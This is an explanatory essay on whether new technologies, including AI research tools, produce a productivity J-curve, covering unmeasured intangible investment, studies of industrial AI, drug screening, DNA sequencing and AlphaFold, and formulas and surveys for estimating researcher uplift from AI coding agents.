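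Established firms may never reorganize much. Bloom and colleagues cite case studies in which existing companies found their management practices hard to change, and research showing that much of an economy's productivity growth comes from better firms expanding and worse ones closing. This resembles what happened in French cotton spinning, so an economy can gain from reorganization even when few of its older firms manage it.

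The computer studies show a lag more clearly than a dip. On average, computers earned about a normal return even over one year, and the losses were at firms whose computers and workers' skills did not match. Economists who think productivity did follow a J-curve look for the missing part of the curve in spending that the usual accounts do not count as investment, such as training workers and redesigning business processes.

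## How unmeasured investment produces a J-curve

Accountants record a machine as an asset, but when a company pays employees to redesign a process or learn a new system, they usually record only the wages, even though the company may benefit for years. Redesigned processes, training and know-how are intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that leaving this capital out of the accounts makes productivity growth look too low in the early years of a general-purpose technology and too high later.

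In the model, a firm that adopts the technology moves some of its workers from making goods to building intangible assets. Statisticians still count those workers' hours as an input but do not count what they build as output, so measured productivity falls. Once the assets are ready, the workers return to making goods, and the assets help them make more. Statisticians count the extra goods but leave the assets out of the inputs, so the workers and machines they do count seem more productive than they are. An earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), gives the example of a firm that moves to online ordering. While its employees write the software and teach customers to use it, they make fewer goods, and the balance sheet does not record what this work produces.

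### A laboratory that builds its own tools

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers who each produce one unit of research a year. In the first year of a reorganization, 20 of them stop doing research and build tooling for AI agents, such as automatic tests and data pipelines. The other 80 carry on as before, so measured output falls from 100 units to 80. In the second year, all 100 do research using the tooling and produce 140 units.

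| | Research produced | Tooling built | Researchers | Tooling used | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First year | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Second year | 140 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 1.40 | 1.17 |

Measured productivity falls by 20% and then jumps by 75%. The last column values the tooling at the 20 units of research the laboratory gave up to build it. Counting the tooling, the laboratory produced 100 units in the first year, 80 of research and 20 of tooling, so its productivity did not change. In the second year, total output grew by 40% to 140 units, but the laboratory also used up the tooling, which lasts only a year in this example. Its input was therefore 120 units, and true productivity rose by 17%. Measured growth was 20 percentage points too low in the first year and 58 points too high in the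 second.

The usual accounts mismeasure productivity in each year, but the errors almost cancel over the whole two-year changeover. Those accounts show 220 units of output from 200 researcher-years, or 1.10 per researcher-year. With the tooling included, the laboratory produced 240 units from 220 units of input, or 1.09 per unit of input.

The correction depends on what the tooling was worth. If it produced all 40 units of extra research, it was worth 40 units rather than 20. True productivity then rose to 1.20 in the year the laboratory built the tooling and returned to 1.00 in the year the laboratory used it. If the tooling was useless and something else caused the later gain, true productivity fell to 0.80 in the year the laboratory built it. Nobody buys or sells a laboratory's internal tooling, so there is no market price to show its value.

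### The growth-accounting formula

Economists usually calculate growth in total factor productivity by taking the growth of output and subtracting what the growth of capital and labor would explain:

measured growth = g_Y − s_K g_K − s_N g_N

Here g_Y, g_K and g_N are the growth rates of output, capital and labor, and s_K and s_N are the shares of income that go to capital and labor. If output and capital both grow by 3%, labor grows by 1%, and capital receives a third of income, the remainder is about 1.3%.

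With unmeasured investment, the calculation leaves out some output and some capital. For a single type of investment, such as software, the 2018 version of the paper derives an error of

true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × v × (g_I − g_S)

The multiplier m is the total value of assets a firm gains for each dollar of recorded investment. If every dollar of software comes with nine dollars' worth of retraining and redesign, m is 10. The share v is recorded investment as a fraction of output, g_I is the growth rate of investment, and g_S is the growth rate of the stock it adds to. When there are several types of investment, economists add up the errors from each type.

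The error changes sign because investment and the stock grow at different rates. When firms first increase their investment, g_I is high, but the stock still consists mostly of earlier investment, so it grows more slowly. The unmeasured output then outweighs the unmeasured input, and measured growth is too low. When investment levels off, g_I falls toward zero while the stock is still growing, and measured growth is too high.

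Suppose m is 10 and recorded investment is 2% of output. If investment grows by 10% a year and the stock by 5%, measured productivity growth is 0.9 percentage points too low. If investment later stops growing while the stock still grows by 3%, measured growth is 0.54 percentage points too high. Once the two growth rates are equal, the error is zero, even if firms still spend heavily on intangible assets. A laboratory that always kept 20 of its 100 researchers on tooling would have no J-curve after the first few years, because the figures would leave out about the same amount each year.

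### Inferring hidden assets from share prices

Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer the value of m in the formula from the stock market. Investors pay for any asset they expect to earn money, including those that accountants leave out. If a firm with an extra dollar of software is worth ten dollars more than an otherwise similar firm, the economists attribute the other nine dollars to the intangible assets that came with the software and to the cost of putting it all in place.

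For research and development, they compared the market value of publicly traded American firms with the firms' recorded assets and accumulated research spending, using data from the early 1960s to 2017. An extra dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about one more dollar of market value, as expected if the accounts are right, while an extra dollar of research capital was associated with two to three dollars. They had no similar data for software and computer hardware, so they assumed a multiplier of 10, a little below an earlier estimate of about 12. The table shows the results from the 2018 version.

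| Type of investment | Multiplier (m) | Corrected productivity level compared with the official one | Investment pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10 | 18.2% higher at the start of 2017 | Still growing quickly |
| Computer hardware | 10 | 4.4% higher at the end of 2016 | Slower in recent years |
| Research and development | 2 to 3 | Almost the same | Steady for decades |

Research spending has a large unmeasured component but hardly affects the result, because firms have long invested in research at a steady pace. Hardware was already in the later part of its J-curve, and its slower growth led official figures to overstate productivity growth by about 0.2 percentage points in 2016.

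In the published version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that productivity was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017, after correcting for software and hardware. The 2018 version put the figure at 22% for the same date. That version also corrected for research spending, but this added almost nothing, so the revision must have come mainly from changes in data or method. The gap between corrected and official productivity built up over many years, and if most of it arose after 1990, official figures understated productivity growth by about half a percentage point a year.

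The correction does not explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 version, it raises estimated growth from 1.63% to 2.53% a year for 1995–2004, and from 0.40% to 0.85% for 2005–2017. This increases the slowdown from 1.23 to 1.68 percentage points, assuming the multiplier stayed the same. Hidden investment could explain more of the slowdown if each dollar of software needed more reorganization in the later period, but the paper does not show that it did.

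### If share prices give the wrong answer

The size of the correction depends heavily on the multiplier, m. The earlier estimate of 12 had a standard error of about 4, so values from roughly 4 to 20 are consistent with it. Because the error in the formula is proportional to m − 1, the correction for software growth could be anywhere from a third to about twice the size of the correction in the 2018 version.

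A high share price can also reflect market power. Investors will pay a lot for a firm that can charge high prices because it has few competitors, even if it has no unusual processes or skills. Crouzet and Eberly, in *Rents and Intangible Capital*, divide the gap between firms' valuations and their investment into three parts: the value of intangible assets, the profits that market power brings on physical capital, and the profits it brings on intangible assets. They find that the two parts involving intangible assets explain much of the gap, particularly in fast-growing sectors. This supports the idea that share prices reflect hidden assets, but it also means that some of those assets' value comes from weak competition rather than higher productivity.

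If economists mistake market power for intangible assets, they will set m too high and add output that nobody produced. They could then dismiss a real fall in productivity as a flaw in the accounts. Shifts in investors' mood can cause the same mistake. The estimated market value of a dollar of research capital varied substantially from year to year, in line with share prices generally, although the know-how inside firms probably did not change that fast. Share prices would be an even worse guide to the value of a laboratory's agent tooling, since they also reflect investors' hopes for every future product.

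### AI in American factories

The dip in the laboratory example was only in the accounting. The 80 people who stayed on research produced as much as before, and the other 20 built something useful. Suppose instead that the 80 produced only 70 units, because agents spoiled some experiments and the colleagues who understood the old pipeline were busy with the new one. The ten missing units would be a real loss, and counting the tooling would bring total output to 90, not 100.

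McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for real losses of this kind in manufacturing. They used Census Bureau data on about 28,500 plants in 2021 and about 55,000 firms between 2012 and 2017. Both surveys came before today's chatbots and agents, so "AI" mostly means predictive systems, such as cameras that learn to spot defects or software that forecasts machine failures. About 23% of plants used any AI in 2021. The economists combined managers' answers into an index of AI use. They report the effect of raising that index by one standard deviation, a measure of how much plants differ.

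Plants with this much extra AI had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after adjusting for size, management, equipment and other factors. Without those adjustments, plants with more AI had higher output. Among the firms, those that took up more AI between 2012 and 2017 lost about 2% relative to the rest. This comparison removes lasting differences between firms but assumes that almost none of them used AI in 2012. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, which suggests that struggling businesses were not more likely to try it.

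A third estimate is much larger, at 44%. It relies on a survey question about what had held back AI use. Plants whose managers did not mention a lack of AI expertise used slightly more AI, by about 0.08 standard deviations, and were less productive. If expertise affects productivity only by increasing AI use, the economists can calculate the effect of AI by dividing the difference in productivity by 0.08, which multiplies it by about twelve. But this also multiplies the effect of any other difference between the two groups of plants.

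McElheran and colleagues checked this assumption in two groups where expertise should not lead to more AI use: workshops that make small custom orders, and firms with a single plant. In both, expertise was not clearly linked to AI use or productivity, which is consistent with the assumption. But the 44% figure applies only to the roughly 3% of plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, and few of these had digitized much of their information. The economists do not consider it typical, and the losses of 1 to 2% are a better guide to the average firm.

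Firms that used more AI in 2017 then grew faster over the next four years. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in output per worker. These figures cover only firms that survived until 2021, so they exclude any that failed partly because of AI. The average firm seems to have regained only about a fifth of its initial productivity loss by 2021, although the study measured productivity somewhat differently in the two periods. The data therefore show productivity falling and starting to recover, but not rising above its earlier path.

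### Which firms lost most

Older firms did worst. The estimates for 2012–2017 imply that one standard deviation more AI raised productivity by about 3% at a five-year-old firm, had no effect at around 13 years, and lowered it by about 2% at a 25-year-old firm. Firms that put more emphasis on new products and new markets lost less than half as much as the average firm, but firms that competed on cost had no such advantage.

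Older plants seem to have lost more because they gave up practices that had worked. When AI use rose at plants more than 25 years old, fewer frontline workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that the loss of such practices explains about half of the fall in productivity at these plants. The calculation uses the same survey question about expertise as the 44% estimate, so the share is uncertain. But the finding suggests that a reorganization may do real damage when managers remove a routine that a new system appears to replace, and only later discover what else the routine did.

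Plants that adopted AI also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. McElheran and colleagues conclude that the losses were not just due to measurement. The larger stocks of unfinished goods are good evidence of disruption on the factory floor, since many American manufacturers try hard to keep them low. But these plants were probably also training people and redesigning processes, and the study's productivity figures leave out the value of that work. Some of the 1 to 2% loss may therefore be an accounting dip, but we cannot tell from the study how much.

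### Measuring a research laboratory

An accounting dip is accurate for someone who only wants to know how fast research is moving. The laboratory in the example produced 20% less research in its first year, and anyone waiting for the results had to wait longer. The figure misleads people who use it to judge whether agents make researchers more productive, or to forecast the next year. They might conclude from the first year that the agents had failed. If they began measuring in the second year, they might project 75% annual growth, although most of that jump came from 20 people returning to research and from tooling that the laboratory had already invested in.

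If productivity really dips and the 80 remaining researchers produce only 70 units, total research falls by 30. Ten of those units are lost output rather than investment, so a manager who counts all 30 as investment will expect too large a return. The lost output may come back as people get used to the agents, or the laboratory may have lost something it needed, as the older factories did. An observer who measures only during the disruption could mistake a temporary loss for a permanent one.

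The choice of measure can hide either dip. If a laboratory measures output by merged code, tooling counts as output, and the first year may look like a boom even though less research gets done. Experiments that time people on single tasks usually leave out the months that others spent preparing the tools, so a static bottleneck estimate based on those experiments will also miss the dip.

Results for a single team can mislead as well, because one team does the work of building the tooling while other teams get much of the benefit. McElheran and colleagues found signs of this in manufacturing, where plants were more productive if other plants in the same firm used AI. They estimate a gain of around 40%, but the estimate depends on the same survey question about expertise, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

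A laboratory could separate the two dips with fairly simple records of how many hours people spent on tooling and whether the researchers who did not work on it kept up their usual output. If they did, the fall in research came from moving people to tooling. The laboratory would also have to check, some months later, whether anyone still used the tooling. If a better model has made it obsolete by then, the investment was much smaller than the hours spent on it suggest.

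## What earlier research tools did to the pace of science

Laboratories produce findings, which are harder to count than goods and can take years to turn into anything useful. Biology has three well-known cases in which a new tool made one step of research many times cheaper: automated drug screening, DNA sequencing, and AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. These cases give some idea of whether research tools raise productivity only after a delay, as electric motors and computers did.

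### Drug screening

Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein in the body and change what it does. To find one, chemists make many candidate molecules and test them. In the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry let them make thousands of related molecules at once by joining the same building blocks in many combinations. In high-throughput screening, robots then tested those molecules against a protein in trays of tiny wells.

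Drug companies got fewer new drugs for their money even as their research tools improved. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell reports that the number of new drugs American regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. Companies spent far more on each approved drug, while the number of approvals did not fall. Scannell and three colleagues named the trend "Eroom's Law" in a 2012 article, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips. The article estimated that combinatorial chemistry had raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year about 800-fold, and that the cost of screening a library of molecules had fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

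The bottleneck was predicting whether a molecule that did well in the laboratory would help patients. Companies judge candidates with models of a disease, such as cells in a dish or sick mice. A model has high "predictive validity" if it ranks candidates in the same order as tests in patients would. Scannell argues that predictive validity generally matters more than testing tens or even hundreds of times as many candidates.

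A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a company picks the candidate that scores highest in its model, and that both the scores and the true benefits follow a bell curve. The expected benefit of the winner is

expected benefit = ρ × m(N)

Here ρ is the correlation between the model's scores and the true benefits, and m(N) is the average top score among N candidates, in standard deviations above the mean. The top score averages about 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.9 for 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, testing 100 times as many candidates raises the expected benefit from about 1.25 to 1.93. If the correlation also falls to 0.33, almost all of that gain disappears.

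Scannell thinks the models did get worse on average, largely because earlier research had succeeded. Once a good drug loses its patent, it becomes a cheap generic that any new drug for the same disease has to beat. Generics rose from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% now. Companies therefore moved to diseases that lacked good models, such as advanced Alzheimer's. They also gave up some productive methods for good reasons, such as the 1950s and 1960s practice of trying experimental drugs on patients in ways that would horrify people today. The 2012 article added two other causes: regulators had become more cautious, and companies tended to respond to problems by adding staff and money.

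Companies reorganized around the new tools by building large screening programs that began with a single protein in a dish, where earlier researchers had often begun with a sick animal or a patient. This may have been the wrong reorganization, since it let them test more molecules without making the tests more informative. Incentives still favored it, because a company can patent a molecule, but rivals can freely use much of what it learns from a better disease model. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials based on results from models that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

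Counting approvals can understate progress because it treats every drug as equal, although the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 did more good than dozens of ordinary drugs. The decline also stopped around 2010. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, and Scannell cites a 2020 paper by Ringel and colleagues that found a modest recovery in approvals per dollar. However, more of the new drugs treat rare diseases and so have fewer potential patients. Without cheap screening, the decline might have been even steeper. Screening may therefore have helped, but its benefits were too small to make up for everything else that was getting harder.

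### DNA sequencing

Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 by 2020. Because DNA specifies the amino acid sequence of each protein, cheap sequencing also gave biologists the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins. They had the sequences of essentially all human proteins by 2003.

A protein's three-dimensional structure often helps explain what the protein does, which its sequence does not show. But finding a structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 to $300,000. Hill and Stein (2026) point out in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that fewer than 0.1% of known proteins have an experimental structure.

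Some laboratories reorganized to catch up. The Protein Structure Initiative, an American program that ran from 2000 to 2017, set up high-throughput pipelines for finding protein structures. Biologists usually choose a protein to answer a particular question about a disease or a cell, but the program chose from large families with no known structures. Mohnen and Gans (2026) report in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that fewer than 3% of the chosen proteins ended up with a published structure, and that each structure cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000. This was somewhat cheaper than the usual experiment, but the saving was tiny compared with the fall in sequencing costs.

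Cheap sequences changed the choice of drug targets less than one might expect. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, but that approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. Much of the research still concerns proteins that scientists knew about before they mapped the human genome. Hill and Stein think this probably reflects habit more than scientific promise.

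Genetics has helped most with rare diseases that have a simple genetic cause. Researchers can identify patients who share a genetic fault and build a laboratory model that reproduces it. Scannell attributes the rise in drug approvals after 2010 to these advantages. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, in which single genes matter less.

The rise came some years after sequencing became cheap, which fits a J-curve, but drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, so there would have been a long delay even if every company had reorganized at once. For the same reason, many of the drugs approved in the early 2010s must have entered development before sequencing prices fell sharply in the late 2000s, and their development probably relied more on older genetic methods.

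### AlphaFold

AlphaFold largely removed the work of getting a first idea of a protein's structure. Through 2016, the winning team's average score in a regular contest for prediction methods rarely passed 40 out of 100. DeepMind's first version scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, about the level the judges considered as good as an experiment. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures for free in July 2021 and over 200 million a year later. Google DeepMind (2025) estimates that finding the same structures by experiment would have taken hundreds of millions of years, and counts over 3 million users.

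Economists have looked at what scientists went on to produce, since counts of AlphaFold's predictions and users don't measure findings. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no known structure before July 2021 with proteins that already had one, for which a prediction added little. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins according to how much of their structure AlphaFold could predict with confidence. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers whose work built on AlphaFold with other structural biologists.

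| Comparison | Output | Difference after AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins without and with an earlier structure | Papers on topics other than structure | 16–25% higher; 35–40% by 2024 |
| The same | Early tests of possible drugs | No clear change |
| Fully and not at all predicted with confidence | All experimental structures | 41% higher |
| The same | Further structures of proteins already studied | 64% higher |
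| Researchers who did and did not build on AlphaFold | Experimental structures | 45–49% higher |
| The same | Papers | 2.5% higher |

Hill and Stein found that biologists published new experimental structures at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release as before, including in the leading journals, even though AlphaFold could replace some of the slow experiments involved. Over 60% of the structures they submitted near the end of the period rested on data they had collected after the release, so they were not just finishing old projects.

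Biologists have good scientific reasons to keep doing experiments. Berkeley Lab reports that about 10% of AlphaFold's most confident predictions contain errors so large that those parts are useless for designing drugs. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need its shape with a drug attached. Hill and Stein suggest that tenured specialists may also simply prefer to keep doing what they are good at.

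Laboratories did change how they ran the experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work out the protein's structure from the resulting pattern. This is easier if they can start from the structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar known structure than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was under 10 points, and more than half of the structures for such proteins started from an AlphaFold prediction. Researchers still had to make the protein, crystallize it and take it to an X-ray source, as before. In this respect, they added AlphaFold to an existing process, much as early factory owners used motors to turn their old line shafts.

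The 41% increase in experimental structures is consistent with the flat total because Mohnen and Gans measured a difference between proteins, which can grow without changing the total if laboratories move their effort from one protein to another. The figure also compares two extremes, and the difference between the best-predicted and worst-predicted quarters of proteins was smaller, at 14%. Even this smaller difference depends on statistical adjustments. In the raw data, experiments increased most for proteins that AlphaFold predicted badly, which Mohnen and Gans attribute to improvements in electron microscopes. The increase in papers that Hill and Stein found is also relative, so some of it may be work that biologists would otherwise have done on better-known proteins.

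Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted almost 50% more structures than their colleagues but published only slightly more papers. Even that small gain in papers may not be due to AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found similar gains for other advanced methods and could not rule out that more productive researchers adopted them sooner. A paper about a protein also needs a question, experiments in cells and an explanation of the results, and AlphaFold makes few of these much faster.

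Drug research shows the same problem at a later stage. In the three years after the release, Hill and Stein found no shift in early drug tests toward proteins whose structures AlphaFold had revealed. The estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many of their tests secret. Biologists usually have to show that a protein matters in a disease before a company starts looking for a drug. By 2024, papers on how these proteins relate to disease had increased sharply compared with papers on the other proteins, so drug tests may follow.

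Economists disagree about whether AlphaFold has led biologists into new territory. Mohnen and Gans found that the number of proteins whose structures were solved for the first time did not increase after AlphaFold's release, and that these proteins tended to be close relatives of ones already solved. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after the release, especially among studies that cited AlphaFold. The answer may depend on how one defines a novel protein. The question matters for the pace of later research because new kinds of structures are training data for the next prediction systems.

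### Lags without a dip

Of the three cases, AlphaFold has the clearest gradual payoff. Mohnen and Gans found that its effect on further structures grew every year after 2021 and was statistically clear by 2023. By 2025, biologists were publishing such structures for fully predicted proteins at more than twice the rate for proteins with no confident prediction. The returns to computers in large firms also grew over several years. Some of the delay with AlphaFold is just the time an experiment takes. Researchers typically submit a structure 11 months after collecting the data, and it becomes public about five months later.

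None of the three cases has a documented dip that turned into a gain because laboratories reorganized. The long decline in drug research began decades before high-throughput screening, and most of its suggested causes have little to do with learning to use new tools. Biologists could download a free AlphaFold prediction and use it in an experiment they already knew how to run. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* suggests that AlphaFold fit in with traditional methods partly because it was free, accessible and accurate. A smaller dip could have escaped notice, because these studies did not record the hours scientists spent learning the tools or rebuilding their methods.

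A laboratory also has less control over its bottlenecks than a factory owner had over a building's layout. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that a biomedical grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and that approval for work with people or animals can take many months more. A laboratory that controls the slow steps may be able to move much faster. Capable, a startup Blekhman describes, announced that it could go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It had built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Only one of the six parts of its system was AI for designing drugs. The company has shortened one cycle of research, which may or may not lead to more successful drugs.

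Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, also expect the gains from AI to depend on training scientists and reorganizing their work. The drug industry's experience shows how a static bottleneck estimate can overstate the gains from a new tool. When screening robots were new, such an estimate would have predicted a modest rise in output per dollar. That prediction would have been too high, because it assumed that the remaining work would get no harder.

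## How estimates change when researchers reallocate their time

A static bottleneck estimate can also be wrong because people change how they spend their time when a task gets faster. When AI speeds up coding, one researcher may write much more code to test ideas that used to be too much trouble. Another may write about as much as before and use the saved hours to read and think. In both cases, the share of time each task took before AI no longer matches how the researcher spends the week.

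Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 400 social scientists were given access to the company's coding agent, Claude Code. After six months, those with access had begun 14% more empirical projects than those without, but had submitted or posted no more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper, so the extra projects could still lead to papers later. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) describe employees turning to a new kind of work, "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to see what the agents are doing. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

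### The uplift formula

How far people should change their mix of work depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. If a researcher divides the week between coding and everything else, and AI speeds up only the coding, the researcher uplift is

U = (w g^(σ−1) + 1 − w)^(1/(σ−1))

Here w is coding's share of working time before AI, g is the speedup on coding and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

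To derive the formula, let x be the amount of code and z the amount of other work, each relative to its level before AI. Economists often write the value of the two together as

Y = (w x^ρ + (1 − w) z^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Before AI, x, z and Y are all 1. Once coding is g times faster, a researcher who wants the largest possible Y from the same hours will spend this share of them on coding:

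s = w g^(σ−1) / (w g^(σ−1) + 1 − w)

Putting the resulting amounts of code and other work back into Y gives U.

When σ is 0, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes Amdahl's formula, 1/(w/g + 1 − w). If coding took half the week and is now eight times faster, the researcher spends 11% of the week on coding and the rest on other work, producing 1.78 times as much of both.

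The formula divides by zero when σ is 1, but it approaches U = g^w as σ approaches 1. In that case, the researcher still spends half the week on coding and gets eight times as much code, for an uplift of 2.83. When σ is above 1, code substitutes well enough for other work that the researcher spends more time on it than before. With the same eightfold speedup, the uplift is 2.18 if σ is 0.5 and 3.66 if σ is 1.5, so a forecaster who knows the exact coding speedup may still be far off on the uplift without knowing σ.

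### Old tasks and new tasks

Suppose σ is 1 and the researcher works 40 hours, half of them on coding. AI lets the researcher do the old week's work 1.78 times faster. But the researcher still spends 20 hours coding and now produces eight times as much code. Without AI, the new week's work would take 180 hours (160 of coding and 20 of other work), which suggests a speedup of 4.5.

The true uplift is 2.83, because eight times as much code with the same amount of other work is worth as much as 2.83 times the old amount of both. The uplift here exactly equals the geometric mean of 1.78 and 4.5 (the square root of their product) because coding took half the week before AI and σ is 1.

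Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that under fairly general conditions the true figure lies between 1.78 and 4.5. With AI, the researcher could keep the old mix of tasks and get 1.78 times as much of everything. Choosing a different mix can only improve on that, so 1.78 is too low. Producing this week's output without AI would take 180 hours, but nobody with 180 hours and no AI would spend 160 of them on coding. A better mix would produce the same value in fewer hours, so 4.5 is too high. Economists have long known the same result for the cost of living, where the measured change depends on whether they price the goods people bought before prices changed or the goods they bought afterwards.

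METR (2026) works through examples with coding speedups of 2x and 5x. The table adds speedups of 8x and 100x, again assuming that coding took up half the week before the speedup and that σ is 1.

| Coding speedup | Speedup on the old week's work | True uplift | Speedup on the new week's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 2.83 | 4.50 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10.0 | 50.5 |

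The choice of tasks hardly mattered when AI made coding twice as fast, but at a hundredfold speedup, the two measures differ so much that they provide little information about the true uplift.

A static bottleneck estimate is based on the tasks researchers did before they reallocated their time, so it should be too low. But the proof of this assumes that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks and know how much AI helps with each. METR notes that people may misjudge how much AI helps them, or may spend time on a task now to learn skills they will need later. If these effects are large enough, the estimate could be too high instead.

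Using old task shares underestimates the gain only if the speedup is also measured on the old tasks. METR makes this criticism of Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They assumed that the tasks Claude helps with made up about 11% of work before AI, and that Claude cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. But the 80% came from requests that people had chosen to bring to Claude. A translator may finish the paragraphs she gives Claude five times faster and gain much less on the rest of her job. METR therefore thinks the estimate is probably too high. Forecasts of research speedup have the same problem if they take coding's share of work from 2023 and its speedup from the jobs that researchers now give to agents.

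### Cadillac tasks

Tom Cunningham of METR uses "Cadillac tasks" to mean low-value work that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Earlier tools had sped up the work, but not enough to make the apps worth building. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which can feel like an enormous gain in productivity. But the apps cannot have been worth months of work, or they would have been worth building before.

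A few Cadillac tasks can greatly inflate an estimate of AI speedup. METR imagines an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. Even if AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the apparent speedup is 3.9x, although the academic has gained only a small website.

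METR (2026) found signs that AI changed which tasks its own staff took on. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven people in January 2026. An AI model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. Compared with the time people actually spent, the speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. For one person, METR also had human estimates for eight code changes. That person would not have made three and a half of them without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without it. Partly for this reason, METR treats its speedups as a soft upper limit on uplift. It also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work people did with Claude's help would not otherwise have happened.

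Some new work is substantial. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes over 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic had put off this sort of cleanup for a long time, so the fixes were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's time. But they may have been worth far more than the time spent supervising Claude.

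Changing task mixes are also a problem for experiments that randomly allow or forbid AI. In METR's (2026) experiment with software developers, 30 to 50% held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR concludes that the experiment missed tasks with large speedups and so probably underestimated AI's effect. But some of the missing tasks may have been Cadillac tasks, and leaving those out would bring the result closer to the gain in value. In a later pilot, METR kept the mix fixed by giving everyone the same script to speed up, but this design cannot measure what people gain by choosing different work.

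### What to ask researchers

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposes estimating uplift by asking people how much faster they would have to be at everything to make up for losing their AI tools. In the worked example, the researcher should answer 2.83. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guessed that the answer for engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.6 at the start of April 2026. If asked how long their current work would take without AI, the same people might give answers implying a speedup of 3 to 20.

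Greenblatt's question also covers work that people lacked the skills to do without AI. Asking how long such work would have taken makes little sense. Greenblatt's question also lets people account for code that is sloppier or that nobody fully understands. But it is hard to answer, because few people have a clear idea of what it would be like to think and hold meetings 1.6 times faster.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median worker reported a threefold gain in speed, while the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked. The gap was in the expected direction, but METR had expected a larger one. Respondents may not have distinguished speed from value very well, and they may have overstated both. Seven people gave answers of ten or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could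 check public work by two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.

Survey respondents may answer based on their current mix of tasks even when the question asks about their old one. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times. Faster coding alone could not explain a fourfold speedup on the old mix if coding took half the week, because even instantaneous coding would only double output. AI may have sped up much of the other work too. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys tend to think of the tasks they do now, and Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

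### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa estimated productivity from how much code people produce instead of asking them. In July 2026 he applied the uplift formula to the eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic and concluded that AI had probably more than doubled researchers' productivity, even if it helped only with coding.

Code output rises because people code faster, because they spend more of their time coding, or both. If M is the increase in output, then

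M = g × s/w

where s and w are the shares of time spent on coding after and before AI. If researchers divide their time in the best way, s follows from the formula given earlier, and the equation becomes

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With M = 8 and w = 1/2, this equation and the uplift formula together give the coding speedup and the uplift for any σ. The table shows some of Kwa's results.

| σ | Implied coding speedup (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
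|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
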